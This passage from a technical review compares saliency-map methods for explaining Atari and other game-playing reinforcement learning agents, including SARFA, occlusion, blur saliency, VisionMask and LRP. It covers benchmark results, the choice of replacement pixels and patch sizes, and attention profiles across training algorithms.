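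The accuracy column exaggerates the difference between VisionMask and the two perturbation methods, SARFA and blur saliency. VisionMask is trained on almost exactly this task, while perturbation scores were never meant to set how much contrast a region keeps. A region with a SARFA score of 0.2 keeps only a fifth of its contrast with the background, even if it is among the most important on the screen. A map that gave every pixel a 1 would leave the screen intact and reach 100%. RISE came close to this, with almost uniform maps and scores above 90% in all three games.

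Deletion is a fairer test because it depends only on the order of the pixels, and SARFA came second on it in every Atari game. Its deletion score was about half that of blur saliency in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. Since SARFA uses the same kind of blur on Atari screens, the improvement should come from how it scores the blurred regions. These results are better evidence than Puri and colleagues' pictures for the idea that focusing on the chosen action helps with Atari agents.

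In the driving simulation, VisionMask barely beat SARFA, with an accuracy of 98.1% against 97.6%. The agents there and in VizDoom were DQNs with small input screens, where a blurred patch of fixed size covers a larger share of the picture. Either the type of agent or the screen size could explain why the perturbation methods did better in these two environments.

Zuo and colleagues also showed nine maps to 63 people and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. More than 89% of the answers were positive. The participants saw no maps from other methods and did not have to predict or solve anything, so the answers may reflect only how convincing the maps looked, as Huber and colleagues warn.

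Removing highlighted objects and running the agent again gives more direct evidence. In Enduro, Zuo and colleagues erased a car that accounted for 8% of the mask's total, and the agent switched from moving left to accelerating left. In Seaquest, the oxygen bar accounted for 54% of the mask on a frame where the submarine was about to dive with a full tank. After they erased half of the bar, the agent stayed on the surface. This agent's choice of action depends on the oxygen bar, whereas the actor's maps for Weitkamp and colleagues' agent suggested that its choice did not. These examples were selected, though, and the paper does not report how often such removals leave the action unchanged.

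### Errors that a learned explainer adds

A SARFA map can mislead because of the blur or the formula, but each score comes from running the agent on that frame. Once trained, VisionMask produces a map without running the agent. It is fast because it needs only one pass through the explainer per frame, whereas SARFA runs the agent on hundreds of altered screens. But VisionMask's map is a prediction about the agent, so if the map highlights the wrong object, the cause could be the agent or the explainer.

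In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the saliency maps depended on the choice of explainer. They kept the Super Mario Bros agent the same and changed only the type of segmentation network. All three networks preserved the agent's action almost equally well, with accuracy between 94% and 96%, but the insertion score was 67.5% with DeepLabv3 and about 57% with either of the two alternatives.

The training data are another source of error. For each Atari game, the explainer learned from 8,000 frames of a trained agent's play, and the 1,000 test frames came from the same collection. Good scores on those frames do not guarantee good maps in unfamiliar situations, such as the moments before an unusual mistake, which researchers often most want to explain. Running the agent on the masked frame is a quick way to check a map, which fails if the agent's action changes.

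Passing this check is not enough, because the explainer learns through the agent's gradients and can therefore find patterns of partly dimmed pixels that push the agent towards an action for reasons unrelated to its original choice. Erasing whole objects, as in the Seaquest example, is a stricter test.

The size penalty also distorts the maps. Zuo and colleagues want masks for rejected actions to be able to shrink to nothing, but their penalty, as written, grows when a mask is either smaller or larger than the target. With a target of 0.1, the penalty pushes the explainer to highlight about a tenth of the screen even if the decision depends on a two-pixel ball. The total brightness of a mask therefore does not show how much of the screen matters.

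Masks for rejected actions need careful interpretation. In a frame where the agent moves left, the objective mainly requires that the mask for "right" not favour "left". It never requires the mask to make the agent move right. The mask may therefore contain good reasons for moving right, or just things that are not reasons for moving left. Showing the agent only what the mask keeps, and checking whether it then moves right, would help distinguish these cases.

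VisionMask has no mask for the value estimate because its objective uses only the action outputs. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds attention masks for both the policy and the state value into an A3C agent. These masks are part of the agent's own computation, so there is no separate explainer to introduce errors. However, the method requires training a new agent and cannot explain an existing one.

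## Choosing the replacement, patch size and score for a perturbation map

To make a perturbation map, a researcher must choose what replaces the hidden pixels, how large each hidden patch is, how far apart the patches are, and which change in the output to record. Researchers often adjust these settings until the map looks reasonable, but such a map may not match what the agent depends on. Huber and colleagues measured the effect of the settings on Atari agents in a benchmark whose journal version appeared in 2022. With an unsuitable replacement, the best maps did no better than random ones.

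### Five methods and 4,918 settings

The benchmark uses DQNs for four games and 1,000 states from each. DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well, but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The five methods include blur saliency, SARFA and plain occlusion. Plain occlusion covers a square patch with one colour and records the drop in the chosen action's value. Because a DQN has no logits, the blur score adds up the squared changes in all the action values.

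The other two, RISE and LIME, come from image classification. RISE multiplies the screen by many random masks, each blacking out soft-edged regions, and runs the agent on each masked screen. A pixel's score is the average action value over these runs, with each run weighted by how visible the pixel was in it.

LIME divides the screen into "superpixels", groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and runs the agent with many different combinations of them blacked out. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the agent's output based on which superpixels were visible. Each superpixel's weight in this model becomes the score of all its pixels. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the screen, so LIME appears three times in their results.

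The search for settings covered 4,918 combinations. Testing each on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so the search used ten varied states from Ms. Pac-Man. For 28 versions of occlusion, these ten states gave almost the same ranking as the full thousand, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. The settings may suit the other three games less well.

Each method used its best setting that took no more than about three seconds per map: black 2 × 2 patches for occlusion, black circles with a radius of 2 pixels for SARFA, blurred circles with a radius of 3 for blur saliency, and 1,000 masks for RISE. Because of the time limit, blur saliency had to use its third-best setting and occlusion its fifth-best. A faster graphics card would have changed both choices.

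### The insertion test

The insertion test checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really have the most effect on the output:

1. Replace the whole screen with black, or with noise (a random brightness for each pixel).
2. Uncover the 84 most salient of the 84 × 84 positions, about 1.2% of the screen, in all four stacked frames.
3. Run the agent and record its output for the chosen action.
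4. Uncover the next 84 positions and repeat until the whole screen is visible.
5. Plot the output against the share of the screen uncovered, and take the area under the curve.

A good map should make the output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues left out the reverse test, deletion, because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

For the value estimate, they recorded the chosen action's value divided by its value on the full screen, so the curve always ends at 1. For the choice of action, they recorded the centred advantage without rescaling it.

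The division prevents a few states from dominating the average, since action values in Ms. Pac-Man ranged from about 1 to 50. Huber and colleagues chose each scaling because it gave the lowest standard deviation across states. This criterion is weak because dividing every score by ten would cut the standard deviation tenfold without improving the test. They had a better reason to reject a third option, which rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1. The agents sometimes valued the fully hidden screen more than the real one, and the rescaling then turned the curve upside down.

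### Different winners for value and choice

These are the average areas when the hidden pixels were black:

| Map | Ms. Pac-Man: value | Ms. Pac-Man: choice | Frostbite: value | Frostbite: choice | Breakout: value | Breakout: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 5.65 | 0.59 | 3.16 | 0.02 |
| Blur saliency | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.04 | 0.19 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.97 | 0.53 |
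| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 2.40 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 0.29 |
| LIME (best of three) | 2.83 | 0.94 | 5.12 | 0.28 | 7.48 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 2.13 | 0.07 |

In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, occlusion was best for the value and SARFA was best for the choice. In Space Invaders, SARFA was again best for the choice, scoring 0.59 against 0.29 for the next-best method, while LIME scored slightly higher than occlusion for the value, at 1.11 against 1.01. In Breakout, LIME was best for both.

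The results vary widely between states. Occlusion averaged 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man with a standard deviation of 3.2, and LIME averaged 7.48 in Breakout with a standard deviation of 9.6. Averages over 1,000 states are much more stable. The standard error of the occlusion average would be about 0.1 if the states were independent, but frames from the same game are not, so the true error is larger. The averages still support preferring one method for use across many frames, but the methods may rank differently on a single frame.

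SARFA's lead doesn't show that its formula is necessary. The test for the choice measures the centred advantage, but none of the five methods scored regions by the drop in that quantity. Occlusion measured the drop in the action value, which includes the value of the state. The benchmark did not include the natural comparison for SARFA, a version of occlusion that subtracts the mean change over all actions. The search did include occlusion after a softmax, which is SARFA's specificity term, but it also rewarded maps of the value, and the softmax removes most of the information used in those maps.

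A map that restored the full-screen value at the first step and kept it there would have an area of 1, less than a third of occlusion's score in Ms. Pac-Man. Occlusion can score above 1 because it keeps the signs of the contributions. Suppose the full-screen action value is 2, to which the dots contribute 6 and a ghost −4. Occlusion uncovers the dots early and the ghost last, so for most of the test the agent's estimate is 6, three times the full-screen value. The insertion test therefore gives higher scores to maps that separate what raises the action value from what lowers it, as well as to maps that find what matters.

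This puts blur saliency at a disadvantage, because it squares the changes and so loses their sign. It would uncover the ghost early, and the curve would soon settle at 1. Its low scores on the value may be due partly to the missing sign rather than a failure to find the right objects. A fairer test would keep the sign. The benchmark also had no critic, so the result is weak evidence about the critic's map in an actor-critic agent.

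In Breakout, even random maps scored 2.13 on the value, so covering random parts of the screen with black often raised the agent's value estimate. This is possibly because a black patch in the wall looks like missing bricks, and Zahavy and colleagues found that the estimate rises as the agent digs a tunnel. If so, black is a poor neutral replacement in this game, which might explain why Breakout is the exception.

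The maps also show the difference between what affects the agent's value estimate and what affects its choice of action. None of the SARFA maps for Ms. Pac-Man that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display, while maps from the other methods often did.

The display could be dark in the SARFA map because hiding it shifts all the action values equally. It could also be dark because of the scale of the values, since these agents learned from unclipped rewards and SARFA gives low scores to moderate effects when the gaps between action values are large. Measuring how much the centred advantage changes when the display is hidden would distinguish the two explanations.

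### A replacement that can reverse the ranking

Huber and colleagues ran every test a second time with noise in place of black. The two leading methods, which both hid regions with black, fell to the level of random maps or below. The researchers then made new maps with grey patches for occlusion and blurred circles for SARFA, and left the other settings unchanged:

| Map | Output | Ms. Pac-Man: black test | Ms. Pac-Man: noise test | Frostbite: black test | Frostbite: noise test |
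|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | Value | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion, grey | Value | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random map | Value | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| SARFA, black | Choice | 1.70 | −0.74 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| SARFA, blur | Choice | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Random map | Choice | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Changing the replacement restored both methods' performance on the noise test but erased most of their lead on the black test. For occlusion, the replacement mattered more than the choice between methods. Breakout was again an exception, since grey patches didn't help occlusion on the value in that game.

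The reason is probably the background. Covering a black pixel with black changes nothing, so every black pixel gets the same score, and the map can't be used to rank them for uncovering. This does no harm when the hidden screen is black, but when it is noise, the agent needs the dark background back before it can recognise anything, and the map doesn't show which parts of it matter most. Grey patches test the background, and mid-grey is also the average brightness of the noise. Blur may work in a similar way, because it turns dark pixels next to an object grey. Huber and colleagues found this surprising, since researchers use blur partly to avoid depending on a particular colour.

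Studies of image classifiers found the same problem. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* shows that even replacement images that seem neutral affect both the maps and the tests used to evaluate them. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) attributes the problem to the unfamiliar images that these tests create, which often make poor maps score higher than good ones. Unfamiliar images clearly affected the Atari agents too, which often produced negative action values for screens covered in noise. Those values can't be right, because the score never goes down in any of the four games.

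The replacement may also explain part of a disagreement between two benchmarks. On the insertion test by Zuo and colleagues, RISE scored 45.7% in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 15.6% for SARFA and 14.2% for blur saliency. In the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, SARFA's lead over RISE depended on the choice of replacement. On the black test in Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 with black and 0.23 with blur, compared with 0.21 for RISE. On the noise test, SARFA scored −0.74 with black and 1.12 with blur, compared with −0.01 for RISE. The two benchmarks also differed in the type of agent and the recorded output, so the replacement is unlikely to be the only cause.

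### Randomising the output layer

The insertion test measures how well a map works. To check for maps that don't work at all, Huber and colleagues also randomised the network's weights from the output layer down, as in the earlier tests of relevance propagation.

Most of the methods passed, but randomizing the output layer changed blur saliency maps little. That layer turns the network's features into action values, so a map that hardly depends on it can't explain why the agent chose one action over another. LIME's maps also looked too similar on one of the three measures, which compares edges. This is probably a harmless result of LIME drawing the same superpixel borders whatever the weights are.

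Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find the cause of the blur result. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, with the formula from occlusion, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

Some algebra shows why the original score is so insensitive. Let Δh be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be the weights of the output layer. The action values change by WΔh, so the score is ½‖WΔh‖². If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the average score for n actions is

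½ n σ² ‖Δh‖².

The score no longer depends on the weights, except for their overall size. It measures how much perturbing the region changes the hidden layer, ‖Δh‖, regardless of what the network does with those features afterwards. If the trained network's map also mostly follows ‖Δh‖, the two maps will look alike.

The fix changed two things at once, because the occlusion formula both ignores the other actions and keeps the sign of the change. Randomizing the weights turns some positive effects negative, and squaring hides these reversals. Huber and colleagues allowed for maps with every sign reversed, but not for reversals in only some regions. Squaring the change for the chosen action alone would separate the two explanations. For a map of the agent's choice, it is safest to keep the sign and score the centred advantage or log-odds of the chosen action.

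The choice of score may matter less for other agents. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* reports that, in a visual comparison for two robot arms, maps based on the change in logits looked similar to maps based on the change in action probabilities.

### Two definitions of SARFA's relevance term

Anyone who reuses the benchmark should check how its code computes the relevance term K. Puri and colleagues define it as K = 1 / (1 + D), where D compares the other actions' shares after and before the change. The journal version of the benchmark uses the same formula but reverses the order of the comparison in D. In the preprint's appendix, Huber and colleagues set K equal to D.

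The swap makes little difference. In the earlier three-action SARFA example, it changes D for the distractor from 0.111 to 0.120, and the score stays at 0.214.

Setting K equal to D would reverse the meaning of the term. Hiding the ball in that example affects only the chosen action, so D is 0 and the ball's score would fall from 0.348 to 0. The distractor would still score 0.116, making it brighter than the ball. The preprint and the journal version report the same results, and SARFA's strong scores on the choice would be odd with the reversed formula. The appendix therefore probably contains a misprint, but only the code can settle the question. A quick check is to run it on the action values from the example and see whether the ball scores higher than the distractor.

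### Picking a replacement for a particular game

The replacement should look like what the screen would show if the object were absent. On a black background, black patches work well for bright objects. Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA with black patches, used on Ms. Pac-Man, shows which objects' presence matters to the choice of action, and that occlusion with black patches shows which objects' presence matters to the value.

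If the game's background isn't black, a black patch adds a new object to the frame. This shows up in the saliency map as large areas of plain sea or sky lighting up evenly. The game's own background colour is a better replacement there. When Zuo and colleagues trained VisionMask on Super Mario Bros with four replacements, the ranking depended on the metric. The background colour gave the best insertion score, 67.5%, against 56.9% for blur and 51.7% for black. On deletion, where lower is better, black scored 16.8% against 20.4% for the background colour.

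The opposite problem is a saliency of exactly zero across the whole background, even in gaps that plainly matter, such as the tunnel in Breakout. This happens when the replacement is the same colour as the gap. A second map, made with patches in grey or the colour of the bricks, tests whether filling the gap would change the output.

Blur can fail in a more confusing way by creating something the agent mistakes for a real object. This happened with some of the robot-arm agents in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. A sign of this is a bright region in an empty part of the screen where an object could plausibly appear. The paper solved the problem by filling a 5-pixel-radius circle from an average of many recorded frames.

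An average frame suits a fixed camera, but in Breakout it would contain half-bright bricks, because each brick is present for only part of the game. The median of the last few seconds of play should work better. It removes the ball and keeps the current wall, although it also keeps a paddle that hasn't moved.

Another option is to give less weight to altered screens that look unlike real ones. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) does this for image classifiers by adjusting each patch's score according to how typical the altered image looks. For Atari, recorded play would supply plenty of real frames for comparison, but a rare and important situation might also look atypical and be given less weight.

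Whatever replacement is used, it helps to make a second map with a different one. Objects that are bright in both maps are safer to interpret than those bright in only one. Insertion tests should also use at least one replacement that was not used to make the map, and they should always include a random map for comparison.

Starting the test from a blurred screen is common for image classifiers but risky for Atari. *FRInGe* (2026) blurs by averaging over a square window about a tenth of the image's width, or 9 pixels for an 84 × 84 screen. That would leave a two-pixel ball with about 2.5% of its contrast but much of the brick wall intact. Because the wall would be visible from the start, a map that failed to highlight it would score only slightly worse.

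### Patch size and stride

In the search by Huber and colleagues, the smallest patches usually did best:

| Patch width or circle radius | Occlusion, black: score | Seconds | SARFA, black: score | Seconds | Blur saliency: score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.76 | 10.9 | 7.03 | 12.1 | 2.21 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.8 | 1.46 | 3.0 | 3.08 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 2.6 |

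These scores combine the value and the choice and compare only settings of the same method, so they can't be used to rank one method against another. The scores for blur saliency also don't fall steadily as the radius grows. A radius of 7 scored −3.94, while a radius of 9 scored 0.68. Jumps like this may be due to chance, because there were only ten test states.

One-pixel patches are not necessarily the best choice for explaining an agent. The insertion test uncovers individual pixels, so it favours maps with a separate score for each one. Painting a single pixel black changes the action value by roughly the pixel's brightness times the action value's derivative with respect to that pixel. One-pixel occlusion is therefore close to gradient times input, but takes 7,056 runs instead of one backward pass. Like gradients, it can also score every pixel of a ghost near zero if the agent still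 recognises the ghost with one pixel missing.

A patch about the size of the object being studied is a good starting point. When patches are too small, the map looks speckled, or objects have bright edges and dark interiors. When they are too large, every highlight has the size and shape of the patch, and neighbouring objects such as the ball and the paddle merge into one.

The stride is the distance from one patch to the next. The running times for occlusion are consistent with patches laid edge to edge, since doubling the patch width cut the time to about a quarter. With this layout, an object that straddles two patches gets a weaker score than one that fits inside a single patch, so the map looks blocky and the object flickers as it moves. For the circles, the radius also set the stride, so we can't tell from the search which of the two mattered.

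A stride of half the patch width reduces the flicker but requires about four times as many runs. Patches 4 pixels wide, placed every 2 pixels and averaged where they overlap, need about 1,700 runs. At the benchmark's speed, that would have taken just under three seconds.

### Which of the stacked frames to alter

The benchmark altered the same position in all four stacked frames, which works for stationary objects. But a small patch covers a moving ball in only one frame at a time and leaves it visible in the other three. The resulting map shows a row of separate spots along the ball's path, each too faint to reflect the ball's full effect. Measuring that effect requires a patch that follows the ball from frame to frame.

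Altering only the newest frame has the opposite effect. Bricks and score digits remain visible in the three older frames, so they may look unimportant while moving objects stand out. The altered stack can also resemble a game event. A brick that is present in the three older frames but missing from the newest looks like one the ball has just destroyed, and the value estimate may change as a result.

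Altering all four input frames tests whether an object's presence matters to the agent, while altering only the newest tests whether the latest information about the object matters. A separate map for each frame shows whether the agent depends on the object's older positions, but not the effect of removing the object from all four frames at once.

### Scaling the finished map

Scaling does not affect the insertion test, which uses only the order of the pixels, but it changes what a viewer sees. If some regions have negative scores, stretching the map so that its lowest score becomes black gives regions with no effect a middle brightness, and the whole background seems to glow. A colour scale centred on zero, with different colours for positive and negative scores, prevents this.

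A single very strong region can make the rest of the map look empty. Capping the scale at, say, the 99th percentile of the scores makes the weaker regions visible, but the caption should state the cap.

Dividing each frame's map by its own maximum makes the video bright and flickering even during quiet stretches of play. Using one fixed scale for the whole game avoids this. The maps for the value and for the choice of action should each have their own scale, and the caption should give both.

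## Comparing the families on the same agents

Different papers usually use different agents as well as different methods, so it is hard to say why their saliency maps disagree. Most studies that apply several methods to the same agents stay within one family. Huber and colleagues, for example, compared only perturbation methods. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Charlotte Beylier and four co-authors covered all three families. They used LRP for their main results and repeated key parts with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur saliency.

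### From maps to attention profiles

The researchers labelled each pixel in a set of frames with the object it belongs to, added up the saliency inside each object, and averaged the totals over the frames. They call the list of averages, one per object, an attention profile. "Attention" here means a share of saliency, and the networks have no attention layers.

With LRP, the total for object o in one frame is

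h(o) = Σ Rₖ · rₖ(o), where the sum runs over units k of the last hidden layer.

Rₖ is the relevance that unit k receives from the output. A second pass starts from unit k alone with a relevance of 1, and rₖ(o) is the part that reaches the pixels of o. Suppose one unit has a relevance of 2 and passes 0.7 to the ball and 0.1 to the bricks, while another has a relevance of 1 and passes 0.2 to the ball and 0.6 to the bricks. The total is then 1.6 for the ball and 0.8 for the bricks.

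The other three methods do not use the Rₖ weighting. The researchers applied them to the last hidden layer as a whole, took absolute values and normalised each map before adding up the pixels.

They trained 160 agents, using ten random seeds for each of four algorithms in each of Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C (a close relative of A3C) and PPO are actor-critic methods. DQN and QR-DQN output action values, but QR-DQN estimates 50 points of the distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. All the agents had the same convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 512 units.

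Every agent in a game received the same 50 stacks of frames, which came from the play of trained and untrained A2C agents. Each stack had to show all the labelled objects (in Breakout, the ball, paddle, bricks and score) without overlap. Using one set makes the agents comparable, but DQNs may reach screens that A2C agents rarely see. When the researchers collected fresh frames for each analysis in Breakout, some of the shifts during training changed in size, but the final profiles led to the same conclusions.

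### Bricks in Breakout

Early in training, all four algorithms behaved alike. Saliency moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, and it did so before the agents' scores noticeably improved. The algorithms then diverged:

| Algorithm | Final share on the bricks | Final score | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | About 20% | About 400 | Little or none |
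| PPO | About 20% | About 400 | Little or none |
| DQN | About 60% | About 200 | Near-total failure |
| QR-DQN | About 60% | About 400 | Near-total failure |

All four saliency methods placed heavy weight on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN. Weak play alone does not explain this, since QR-DQN scored as well as the actor-critic agents.

To test whether the bricks mattered to play, the *Attention Trajectories* study changed their colour and measured the relative change in reward,

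Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before.

A fall from 400 points to 20 gives a Δr of −0.95. The researchers averaged the reward over ten episodes and repeated the test after every million training steps. Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

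This is good evidence because the test uses only the game score, so it does not depend on any saliency method. It shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied on how the bricks looked. However, the four algorithms form just two clusters, which could differ in many other ways. A stricter test would check whether, among agents trained with the same algorithm, those with a larger brick share lost more reward.

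The size of the brick wall affects comparisons between objects, but it does not explain the gap between algorithms, because all the agents received the same frames. The wall covers hundreds of times as many pixels as the ball, so even a dim wall can have a larger total than a bright ball. The researchers also labelled static objects by their fixed positions, so the brick total probably includes gaps such as the tunnel.

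Profiles differed between algorithms in the other games too. The researchers measured the difference with a statistic, R, that is 0 when profiles from different algorithms are as similar as profiles from the same one, and 1 when the algorithms separate completely. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in each game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings.

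### The replay-buffer test

Unlike A2C and PPO, DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly from the same past moments, which they store in a replay buffer. The researchers suspected that this reuse gives extra weight to rare but informative events, such as particular patterns of bricks. They trained new DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 moments, three agents for each setting.

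The share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60% with larger buffers. DQNs with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably not the only cause.

Changing one setting of the same algorithm gives stronger evidence than comparing four algorithms, although three agents per setting is a small sample. The result doesn't show that rare events are the reason, because a small buffer contains only recent play, which makes the training data more like those of A2C and PPO in other ways too. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also found less relevance on the Breakout tunnel when the replay memory was small.

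### Value or policy?

The gap between the two pairs of algorithms, 60% against 20%, may partly reflect their different outputs. The LRP profile starts from the network's whole output without subtracting what all the actions have in common, so for a DQN it is close to a map of the value estimate, where bricks should matter most. The paper describes the output it explains as the agent's policy. If that means the logits for A2C and PPO, their maps show the policy instead, which would account for part of the gap.

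The replay-buffer test suggests that this is not the whole explanation. A DQN's outputs mean the same thing regardless of buffer size, yet the brick share more than doubled. Gradients, SmoothGrad and blur also showed the gap, even though those maps did not start from any output.

Maps of the shared last hidden layer cannot show whether the bricks matter to the actor or to the critic. For blur, the score becomes ½‖Δh‖², half the squared change in that layer's activity. Ordinary blur saliency also reduces to this score when the output weights are random.

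The recolouring test doesn't fill this gap for A2C and PPO. Their critics play no part in choosing moves after training, so a critic's estimate could be badly wrong on a screen with recoloured bricks without lowering the agent's score. Recording V(s) before and after the recolouring would show any such error.

The LRP profile could separate the heads with little extra computation, because the second pass, from each hidden unit to the pixels, is the same for every output. A researcher could reuse the maps from that pass and change only the weights Rₖ, taking them once from V(s) and once from the centred logit of the chosen action. Only units that had fallen below the relevance cut-off would need new maps.

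### Where the methods disagreed

The methods differed most clearly on custom versions of Pong, each with 50 trained agents. Gradients, SmoothGrad and blur all put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while LRP put more on the objects than any of them. *Attention Trajectories* treats this as support for using LRP as the main method.

A strong focus on objects makes the profiles easier to read, but it isn't evidence of fidelity. A program that outlined every object on the screen would put all its "saliency" on objects without using the network. Agents can also have good reasons to depend on empty space, such as a clear path for the ball.

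Blur maps have a high background share largely because the blurred patch is large. If an output depended only on a two-pixel ball and responded in proportion to how much of the ball the blur removed, then with the usual mask about 2.5% of the map's total would fall on the ball, and nearly all the rest would count as background. The procedure also favored LRP, because LRP weighted the hidden units by their relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. Giving the gradient maps the same weights would show how much of the difference between LRP and the gradient maps comes from the propagation rules.

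The three other methods also put more saliency on the agent's score display in custom Pong than LRP did. The researchers suggest that this saliency is due to the agent's paddle, which sometimes moves close to the display at the top of the screen. If so, the excess should disappear in frames where the paddle is near the bottom. Hiding the display and measuring the change in the logits would be a more direct test.

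In Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks extra weight for A2C and PPO, but the recolouring test barely affected those agents' play. SmoothGrad therefore probably exaggerated the bricks' importance to the policy, though it might still be accurate for the critic.

The Atari comparison is smaller than the main study, covering only Breakout and Space Invaders with five agents per algorithm and game. The researchers write that they trained these agents "for each method", so the methods may not have been applied to exactly the same agents. In both games, the profiles changed similarly during training across methods, but the shares themselves varied. Comparing agents using one method is therefore safer than comparing a share from an LRP map with one from a blur map.

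### Two balls and larger objects

The custom Pong games tested whether profiles predict behaviour. The first version had a single ball, and the second added an extra ball that earned no points. In the third, the agent gained a point for returning the extra ball and lost one for missing it. Saliency was highest on the original ball in the second version and shifted towards the extra ball in the third. All four methods gave the same order, and the difference was clearest in the LRP profiles.

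The researchers then tested 20 agents from each version on 100 trials. In each trial, both balls reached the paddle's side at the same time, too far apart for the agent to hit both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still hit it sometimes, and it had some weight in their profiles. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the preferences.

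The match between saliency and behaviour is encouraging, but the rewards could have produced both. The opponent's paddle follows the first ball, as in ordinary Pong, so blurring only that ball may understate how much the agent depends on the ball's position.

In another experiment, the researchers doubled the ball's size and left the paddles unchanged. The ball's share of saliency rose even in untrained networks, which have no strategy yet, so object size alone can affect a profile. Changing the ball's speed avoids this problem because the objects look the same. With a faster ball, trained agents put more saliency on their own paddle, eventually more than on the opponent's. The researchers think this reflects the smaller margin for error.

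In a forerunner of the method, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, averaged relevance over an object's pixels with nonzero relevance instead of summing it. This can reverse the ranking of two objects. For example, 100 pixels of relevance 1 have a total of 100 and an average of 1, while a single pixel of relevance 5 has a total and an average of 5. The 2024 study also recorded which combinations of objects each hidden unit responded to, which separate totals for each object don't show. Units mostly responded to balls alone or to balls together with one of the paddles.

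### Other tests of the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* collected 46 claims from 11 papers. Of these, 21 used gradient maps, 11 perturbation maps, 5 object maps and 9 attention maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. To test such claims, the researchers altered games and mapped the same A2C agents with gradients, blur and object removal. When they changed the displayed score in Amidar, the correlation between the loss of reward and the change in the display's saliency was 0.26 to 0.29 for gradients, 0.04 to 0.27 for object saliency and −0.10 to −0.02 for blur. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The methods also differed on enemies. In ordinary play, blur saliency was somewhat higher for enemies near the player, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. This pattern mostly disappeared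 when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance was probably not the cause.

Chen and colleagues, whose reconstruction test also included SARFA, found more support for perturbation methods. They adapted existing attribution methods into what they call behaviour-level attributions, and used these to build the functions that reconstruct the agent's moves. Across several Atari games, perturbation methods reconstructed the moves significantly better than the alternatives. This doesn't contradict the custom Pong result, because the two tests measure different things. A map can highlight parts of the background and still correctly show that a dot favours "left" over "right". The reconstruction test is more relevant for explaining a choice of action.

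None of these tests can check a saliency map against a complete set of known answers. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) provides such answers for the console. The researchers rebuilt the Atari 2600 as two programs that let gradients pass through the machine, and both exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator in 64 games. In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient from the screen to the joystick was zero, even though the joystick moves the cannon, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. When the researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. The example shows that a blank gradient map can be wrong, which is certain here because the console's wiring is known. But the emulator shows only how the game turns joystick moves into pixels, not why a trained agent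 chooses a move. The paper did not study any agents or rank saliency methods.

### The methods side by side

The entries in the first table follow from each method's formula and usual settings, except for the two times in seconds, which Huber and colleagues measured.

| Method | Output explained | Sign | Unit scored | Access needed | Cost per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian saliency | Any single output | Lost if the map uses absolute values | Pixel in each frame | Network weights | One backward pass (20 for SmoothGrad with 20 samples) |
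| Grad-CAM | Any single output | Negative scores removed | Cell of a coarse grid | Weights and last convolutional layer | One backward pass |
| LRP | Any single output, though positive-only rules may not tell outputs apart | Depends on the rule | Pixel in each frame | Weights and all layers | One backward pass |
| Blur saliency | State value, or all logits together | Lost by squaring | Blurred patch | Inputs and outputs | 257 runs |
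| Plain occlusion | Chosen action's value | Kept | Square patch | Inputs and outputs | 1,765 runs with 2 × 2 patches (2.8 seconds) |
| Object saliency | Chosen action's value | Kept | Detected object | Inputs, outputs and an object detector | One run per object, plus one |
| SARFA | Chosen action compared with the others | Reliable only when the chosen action's share falls | Patch or object | Inputs and all action outputs | One run per patch or object, plus one (3.0 seconds with small circles) |
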